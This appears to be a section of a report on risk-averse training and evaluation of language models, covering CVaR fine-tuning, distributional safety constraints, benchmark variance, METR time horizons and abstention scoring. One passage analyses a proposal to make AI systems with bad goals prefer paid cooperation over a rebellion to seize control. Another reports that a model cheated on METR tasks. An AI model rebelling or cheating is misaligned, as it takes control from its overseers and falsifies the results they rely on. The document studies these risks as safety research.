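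The theorem also assumes that the strategies are fixed. Training might instead teach a model to make fewer mistakes when it uses a particular strategy, which would raise its success rate without making other strategies less likely. Whether the theorem's conditions hold for real models has to be tested. Published results for GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B show the predicted crossing on one benchmark, Omni-MATH. According to Liu, the trained model led the original by 14.9 percentage points with one attempt and 3.0 with 64, but trailed by 0.8 with 256. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, the trained model was still not behind after 256 attempts.

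Other experiments have raised both measures. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several methods that give different weights to hard problems and tested it on five benchmarks.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% |

MaxRL maximises the logarithm of each problem's success rate, so doubling the rate is worth the same at 1% as at 40%. Sun and colleagues show that the exponential objective behind RS-GRPO lies between plain average reward and MaxRL, and approaches MaxRL as b grows. CurveRL instead ranks problems by success rate, and gives more weight to problems near the bottom of the ranking and to success rates shared by many problems. The ranking comes from the previous ten training steps, because the average rank in an up-to-date ranking would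 always be the same, so training could not improve it.

These results are compatible with the theorem. The theorem compares a trained model with its original, so one training method can still be better than another on both measures. GRPO may lose more pass@k than necessary for its gain in pass@1. The comparison with the original models is harder to interpret. RS-GRPO raised pass@1, and three of the trained models still outperformed their originals at 1,024 attempts, but the original Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better than their trained versions at high numbers of attempts. The first three models may not meet the theorem's conditions, or their originals may overtake them only beyond 1,024 attempts. The distinction hardly matters for a user limited to 32 or 64 attempts.

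### Training against the worst answers

Open-ended answers receive graded scores, so the worst answers to a single prompt can differ in quality. Training can then improve CVaR, the average score of a model's worst answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model that predicts people's judgements. An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, generates answers, ranks them by reward and learns from the lowest-ranked ones.

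Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a threshold instead of a ranking. The CVaR over the worst fraction a of answers is the highest value, over all thresholds t, of

t − (1/a) × the average shortfall below t.

An answer above the threshold has no shortfall. Model V scores 95 with probability 0.7 and 5 otherwise, so the best threshold for the worst half of its answers is 95. The average shortfall across all answers is 0.3 × 90 = 27, and 95 − 2 × 27 = 41, the CVaR calculated earlier. Training can then treat an answer scoring 95 as worth 95 and an answer scoring 5 as worth 95 − 2 × 90 = −85, which also average 41. A second, small network learns the threshold for each prompt. The threshold has to move as the model improves, which lets the method pursue a rank-dependent goal that a fixed reward cannot express.

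The researchers also wanted one model to serve users with different attitudes to risk. They gave the model the fraction a as an extra input, which controls how it mixes five small sets of additional parameters. During training the fraction was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the main tests used the values in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The table gives its harmlessness scores, which another model assigned. Higher scores mean safer answers.

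| Version | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| No training, but risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Risk-averse RLHF on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate risk-averse RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model did almost as well as a separate model for each level, and the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs (about 0.2). It needed only about 1% more parameters than the original. When another language model compared the answers, it chose those from the separate models 53% to 56% of the time.

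The table shows no loss from caution, since training on the worst 10% also gave a better score for the worst 80%. A second task, completing film reviews in a positive tone, did show a loss. Each review's score was the probability, according to a classifier, that it was positive. For the worst 80% of reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.79, and the one trained on the worst 90% scored 0.89. But the model trained on the worst 90% reportedly scored only 0.29 on its worst 20%. Since no review can score more than 1, its average over the worst 80% could be at most 0.82, so at least one of its two figures must be wrong or affected by noise. The scores also varied by about 0.25 between training runs. These results are therefore weak evidence about how much caution lowers average quality.

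### Constraining the whole distribution of harm

Another approach maximises average helpfulness while limiting harm. Safe RLHF limits average harm, so many very safe answers can make up for a few dangerous ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the new model's whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would stochastically dominate the reference, so that its worst answer is no more harmful than the reference's worst, its second worst no more harmful than the reference's second worst, and so on.

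Because this ideal is hard to optimise, their method, RAD, relaxes it. RAD ranks each model's answers by harm, measures how much safer the new model is at each rank, and requires the average improvement to be at least 10 points. Ranks where the new model is more harmful count as zero. Suppose the reference model's answers all have a harm score of 0, and the new model's are equally likely to score −40, −20, 0 or 20. The average improvement is (40 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = 15, which meets the requirement even though a quarter of the new model's answers are more harmful. To prevent this, RAD can give more weight to the most harmful ranks. If only the worst quarter counted, the average improvement would be zero and the new model would fail the requirement.

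The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with several sets of weights and compared it with Safe RLHF. The last column shows how GPT-4o-mini judged the harmlessness of the two models' answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Training | Safe answers on the main test | Safer than, tied with and less safe than Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55% | – |
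| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38%, 22% and 40% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28%, 52% and 20% |
| RAD, weight only on the worst answers (CVaR) | 97% | 29%, 47% and 25% |

Giving more weight to the worst answers worked better than weighting all answers equally. The CVaR version reduced harm among the worst answers compared with Safe RLHF, but its average harm was higher because its training did not reward making acceptable answers safer. It also lost to Safe RLHF more often in helpfulness comparisons, while the exponential version was about as helpful. Its small lead on HarmBench is within the variation between the three training runs.

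Risk-conditioned training looks at the worst answers to each prompt, while RAD pools answers from all prompts, so its worst answers may mostly come from a few dangerous requests. As with the mathematics methods, a developer has to specify what varies before calling a method cautious. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* instead defines risk as how far the trained model's choice of tokens drifts from the original model's, though an answer can be bad without drifting far.

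### Would trained caution carry over to large stakes?

All these methods change how good or harmful a model's answers are, but they do not show how the model itself would choose between gambles, which matters when it acts as an agent. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AI systems to be cautious about resources such as money and computing power. This is meant to make a system with bad goals accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on a rebellion that might fail.

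The proposal uses a concave utility function of wealth, 1 − e^(−0.01w) in its main example, so it keeps the independence axiom. With this function, a system that thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating would prefer that to a 50% chance of gaining control of everything, because its utility can never exceed 1. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that training could produce such an attitude, partly because developers can easily reward it accurately. The attitude need not match the formula closely, as long as the system generally prefers a likely, modest payment to a less likely successful rebellion.

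Developers cannot offer a model control of everything during training, so they have to rely on caution learned from smaller gambles. The trouble is that many rules agree about small gambles and disagree about large ones. Four of them would all take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing:

| Rule learned | 51% chance of $394 or 50% chance of $1 trillion | 51% chance of $394 or 99% chance of $10 |
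|---|---|---|
| Forethought's utility function | $394 | $394 |
| Square root of the amount won | $1 trillion | $394 |
| Amount won, with squared probabilities | $1 trillion | $394 |
| Always choose the likeliest prize | $394 | $10 |

The second and third rules would not prevent a rebellion. The fourth would, but it would also lead a system to steal $10 when success was almost certain, rather than cooperate for a larger payment. Training with prizes of a few thousand dollars could distinguish these four rules. But a model might follow the intended formula throughout its training range and behave differently beyond it.

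A test with ordinary sums could also miss a degree of caution that would be enough to prevent a rebellion. Forethought describes a less cautious system, with 0.000001 in place of 0.01, that would find $1,000 for certain about as good as an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. That system looks almost risk neutral, yet in the first choice in the table it would accept about $3.94 million, where the more cautious system would accept $394.

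The training results so far give little evidence about whether trained risk attitudes carry over to larger stakes. The risk-conditioned model handled new risk levels well, but those levels lay between ones it had seen in training. HarmBench tested RAD on new kinds of prompts, not on gambles. Even without special training, a model's caution can change with the stakes, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did when the gambles grew larger. A convincing test would train a model only on small sums, then vary the size of the prizes and the subject of the decision. It should also include choices where the intended attitude favours taking a risk, because otherwise a model that had only learned to pick the safest option would pass.

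## How should an evaluation count variation between runs?

An average score does not show whether training has made a model more consistent. Running each task several times can, but the results mix three kinds of variation. The measured average is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of tasks and runs. Success rates differ between easy and hard tasks. Results also vary between runs of the same task, and only this variation makes a model's answers a lottery for users, who may get a different result by asking the same question twice.

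### Separating tasks from runs

Suppose an evaluator picks M tasks at random from a large population of tasks and runs an agent N times on each. The agent's chance of success on a task is ρ, which differs from task to task. As Milletarì and Kundu show, the variance of the agent's measured average is

(variance of ρ between tasks)/M + (average of ρ(1 − ρ))/(MN).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the measured average typically falls from the true one. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

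The table applies the formula to three agents that succeed 80% of the time on average, each tested on 100 tasks.

| Agent | Variance between tasks | Variance between runs | Standard error, 1 run per task | Standard error, 10 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 0.16 | 0 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Always solves 60% of tasks and solves the rest half the time | 0.06 | 0.10 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
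| Solves every task 80% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points |

The two variances add up to 0.16 for every agent, because the total depends only on the average success rate. An evaluator therefore cannot tell these agents apart by running each task once, however many tasks the benchmark has.

The standard errors apply to the whole population of tasks. Someone who cares only about these 100 tasks can ignore the variance between tasks. With ten runs, the standard errors are then 0, 1.0 and 1.3 points.

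Evaluators can make their results look too precise by treating repeated attempts as new tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. Counting the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3 points.

Comparing two models task by task reduces the standard error of the difference between them, because both face the same mix of easy and hard tasks. On 98 retail tasks, Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model succeeded 64.0% of the time before further training and 67.9% afterwards. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, but the standard error of the difference, calculated task by task, is only 0.8 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Although the average rose, the model did not improve on every task. Its success rate rose on 45 tasks, fell on 16 and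 stayed the same on 37.

A standard error describes the test rather than the model, so evaluators should report it beside the score and never subtract it from the score. If they subtracted it, the agent that solves every task 80% of the time would score 76.0 after one run per task and 78.7 after ten, even though the agent had not changed. A provider that must commit to a model before knowing its true success rate faces a risk that all its users share, but it can reduce that risk by testing more.

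### How many runs are enough?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much luck affects a benchmark score based on one run. They tested 12 combinations of model, software and temperature, running each ten times on the same 500 software repairs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A developer who runs an agent once before a change and once after it could therefore mistake luck for an improvement of two or three points.

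The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of s points and the true difference is d points, each agent needs about (4s/d)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The median standard deviation in the experiments was 1.5 points, so each agent would need about nine runs to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect a difference of one. These numbers apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks, and the agents might compare differently on other repairs.

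A standard deviation of 1.5 points in the average score over 500 tasks can reflect much larger variation on individual tasks. If the tasks vary independently, the variance between runs on a typical task is 500 times that of the average score, or 0.015² × 500 = 0.11. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym software, had this standard deviation and solved 34.4% of tasks. The total variance of its pass/fail results was 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so roughly half of it came from differences between runs. The agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

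### A consistency score that rewards failure

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

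Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it is 1 minus the variance between runs, rescaled so that the largest possible variance counts as 1.

| Success rate on a task | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1 |

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend on ability, and their formula achieves this. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task 80% of the time scores 0.36. But an agent that always fails also scores 1, and one that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time drops from 1 to 0. Someone who chose agents by consistency alone could therefore end up with one that never works.

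Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% cannot succeed in exactly half of five runs, and its measured consistency averages 0.2 instead of 0. This matters more when comparing studies that use different numbers of runs than when comparing models in the same study.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one score. Robustness is how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats, and predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. The combined score improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

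The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is the formula. When a model starts to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to fail every time, its accuracy rises and its consistency falls. Comparing consistency only on tasks that both models usually solve would help distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, slow progress in consistency does not mean the newer models are less useful.

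Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the combined score and treat it as a separate constraint, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. However, their safety score is also an average. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with violations and the average severity of those violations. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. Readers therefore need the number of violations at each level of severity, which the researchers also published for τ-bench.

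### Subtracting a penalty for spread

For answers with graded scores, the simplest way to count variation between runs is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Model V, which scores 95 with probability 0.7 and 5 otherwise, has a mean of 68 and a variance of 0.21 × 90² = 1,701. Subtracting 0.005 points per unit of variance leaves 59.5, just below the 60 that model S always scores. This method approximates the certainty equivalent under the exponential utility 1 − e^(−x/100), which is 58.7 for V.

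A larger deduction for variance can penalise a model for improving. Suppose a model scores 20 nine times out of ten and 80 otherwise. Its mean is 26 and its variance is 324, so deducting 0.01 per unit of variance gives it a value of 22.8. If its best answers rise to 100, the mean rises to 28, but the variance rises to 576 and the value falls to 22.2. The improved model never does worse and sometimes does better, so ranking it lower violates stochastic dominance.

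Let λ be the deduction per unit of variance. A small increase in a score x changes the model's value in proportion to 1 − 2λ(x − mean). On a scale from 0 to 100, x is never more than 100 points above the mean, so an improvement cannot lower the value if λ is at most 0.005. But λ has to be above 0.0047 to put S ahead of V. An evaluator who wanted to be more cautious than a λ of 0.005 allows would need a different measure to be sure of never penalising an improvement. One option is to subtract V's Gini deviation, which never penalises an improvement. A user who squares probabilities does this in effect.

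### The worst answers, on one task or on many

CVaR, the average score over a chosen fraction of the worst answers, also respects stochastic dominance, but evaluators have to specify whether they take the worst answers from all tasks together or from each task separately. In the earlier example, one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and the other solves every task 80% of the time. If the evaluator pools all runs of all tasks, the worst fifth are failures for both agents, so both have a CVaR of 0. If the evaluator takes the worst fifth of the runs on each task and then averages over tasks, the first agent scores 80% and the second scores 0. The pooled figure suits a user who does not know which task will come next, while the average over tasks isolates variation between runs.

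In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) applied CVaR across tasks. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three language models score each answer for harm, and averaged each model's worst 5% of scores. Two of the three judges were also among the models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly less harmful on average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but more harmful in its worst answers (3.78 against 3.50). The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, and the uncertainty was too large to separate some models with similar results, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them all. They scored only one answer per prompt, so their results cannot show whether a harmful answer was typical of the model or an unlucky run.

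Measuring the worst answers precisely takes more runs than measuring the average. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard error formula that covers both. For V after 100 runs, the formula gives a standard error of 8.2 points for the average of the worst half of answers and 4.1 points for the overall average. An evaluator would therefore need 400 runs to measure the worst half as precisely as 100 runs measure the overall average.

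### What everyone can agree on

Evaluators can sometimes rank two models without choosing an attitude to risk. If one model stochastically dominates another, everyone who wants higher scores should prefer the dominant model, however cautious or bold they are.

A less demanding test covers only cautious users. A model passes against another if its worst answers have at least as high an average score as the other's for every fraction of answers, from the single worst answer to all of them. A model that always scores 70 passes against V, whose average rises from 5 to 68 as the fraction grows. Everyone for whom extra points have diminishing value should therefore prefer that model to V. So should everyone who values all points equally but weights probabilities with a convex function, because their valuation is a weighted average of CVaRs for different fractions.

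Neither S nor V dominates the other on either test. S is more likely to reach 60, V is more likely to reach 95, and V has the higher CVaR only for fractions above about 77%. Reasonable users can therefore disagree about which to choose.

With only a few runs, one option can appear to dominate another when it doesn't. Ten runs of V would all score 95 about 3% of the time, and V would then seem to dominate S. Pooling tasks can also mislead. Suppose one agent solves task A 90% of the time and task B 10% of the time, while another solves A 40% of the time and B 50% of the time. The first agent dominates on the pooled results, 50% to 45%, but someone who only needs task B should choose the second agent.

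### How likely does success have to be?

Many users face a simpler decision: whether to rely on a model at all. Suppose a right answer is worth g, a wrong one costs c, and doing without an answer is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, relying on the model is worth pg − (1 − p)c. This is positive when

p > c/(g + c).

A user should therefore require a 50% chance of success if a failure does as much harm as a success does good, 80% if the harm is four times the good, and 99% if it is 99 times the good.

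METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reports results at the first two of these levels. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five. Length means the time a human expert would take. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

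| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain this reversal, but it shows how a ranking can depend on the success rate a user needs.

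The file had no figures for newer models. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons does not measure variation between runs, because it also reflects differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest. If its overall success rate was 50%, at most about a third of the variance in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same task. A user who learned which tasks GPT-5 always solves could rely on it for those, even if they were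 longer than its 80% horizon.

The horizons also depend on how METR measures difficulty and success. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. In that range, a small increase in the required success rate can greatly shorten a horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the confidence intervals widen by 14% when they include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The way METR counts cheating can matter much more. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

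A 99% horizon would be more useful to someone for whom failures are very harmful, but METR does not report one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the grader wrongly rejected every answer to one task in 100, even a perfect agent would score 99%.

### Making it worthwhile to say "I don't know"

Evaluators can let the model decide whether to answer. If wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) instead gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than τ. If τ is 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so a model should answer only if it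 is more than 85% sure.

These points can serve as the utilities of the three outcomes, so a user who maximises expected utility can express caution by choosing a higher τ. A user who squares probabilities would value answering at p² − τ. With τ at 0.85, this user would want the model to be more than √0.85, or 92%, sure before answering. An evaluator could satisfy this user by raising the scoring rule's τ to 0.92. One adjustable scoring rule can therefore serve both kinds of user for a single decision to answer or abstain.

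In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2024 responded to such penalties. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is more than 89% sure. On difficult science questions, the models averaged −3.47 per question even though the prompt explained the scoring. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Under scoring that made even a random guess worthwhile, the models still refused some questions. They usually chose well in gambles that involved no science. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the final decision in separate prompts raised the average score to −1.31, still worse than refusing every question.

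More recently, Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide whether to show Qwen3-14B's answers. On one set of trivia questions, the system answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% when using a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among those answers was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On a second set, the system still scored below one that always abstains. Evaluators should include that baseline because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a model can meet any limit on risk by never answering.

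### Reporting the choice between S and V

No single measure suits every user, so evaluators should publish the score of every run on every task. Users can then apply their own attitudes to risk and give more weight to the tasks they need. Evaluators should next check whether one model dominates the other, since every user would then prefer the dominant model. Neither S nor V dominates the other, so the evaluator has to show how the choice depends on the user.

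How an evaluation should count variation depends partly on how people will use and check the answers. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. Suppose a user of V rejects 90% of its useless answers and none of its good ones, and asks S after each rejection. They then get a 95 with probability 0.7, a 60 with probability 0.27 and a 5 with probability 0.03.

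The evaluator can then report certainty equivalents under several risk attitudes and the point at which each ranking changes. All the figures below can be compared with S's 60.

| Attitude | V alone | V with the check and S as a fallback | Chance of a 95 at which V alone overtakes S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 68.0 | 82.9 | 61% |
| Exponential utility, 1 − e^(−x/100) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 71% |
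| Square-root utility | 56.2 | 80.7 | 73% |
| Squared probabilities | 49.1 | 73.9 | 78% |
| Average of the worst half | 41.0 | 70.7 | 81% |
| Average of the worst tenth | 5.0 | 43.5 | 96% |

Without the check, only the user who ranks models by average score chooses V. If the check costs nothing, everyone except the user who looks at the worst tenth chooses V with S as a fallback. If the check were perfect, that user would choose the combination too, because it would never score below 60 and would usually score 95.

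An evaluator can also use the last column to check whether they have done enough runs. Suppose V scored 95 in 14 of 20 runs. Its estimated chance of a 95 is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The range within two standard errors, from about 50% to 90%, includes the switching point for every attitude except the last, so 20 runs are enough to settle the choice only for a user with that last attitude.

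If the true chance is 70%, the averager would need about 110 runs for their switching point to be two standard errors from 70%, and the square-root user would need about 740. The user with exponential utility would need about 5,000, because V is almost as good as S for them. This user would lose the equivalent of only 1.3 points per answer by choosing the wrong model, so the extra runs would probably not be worth paying for.
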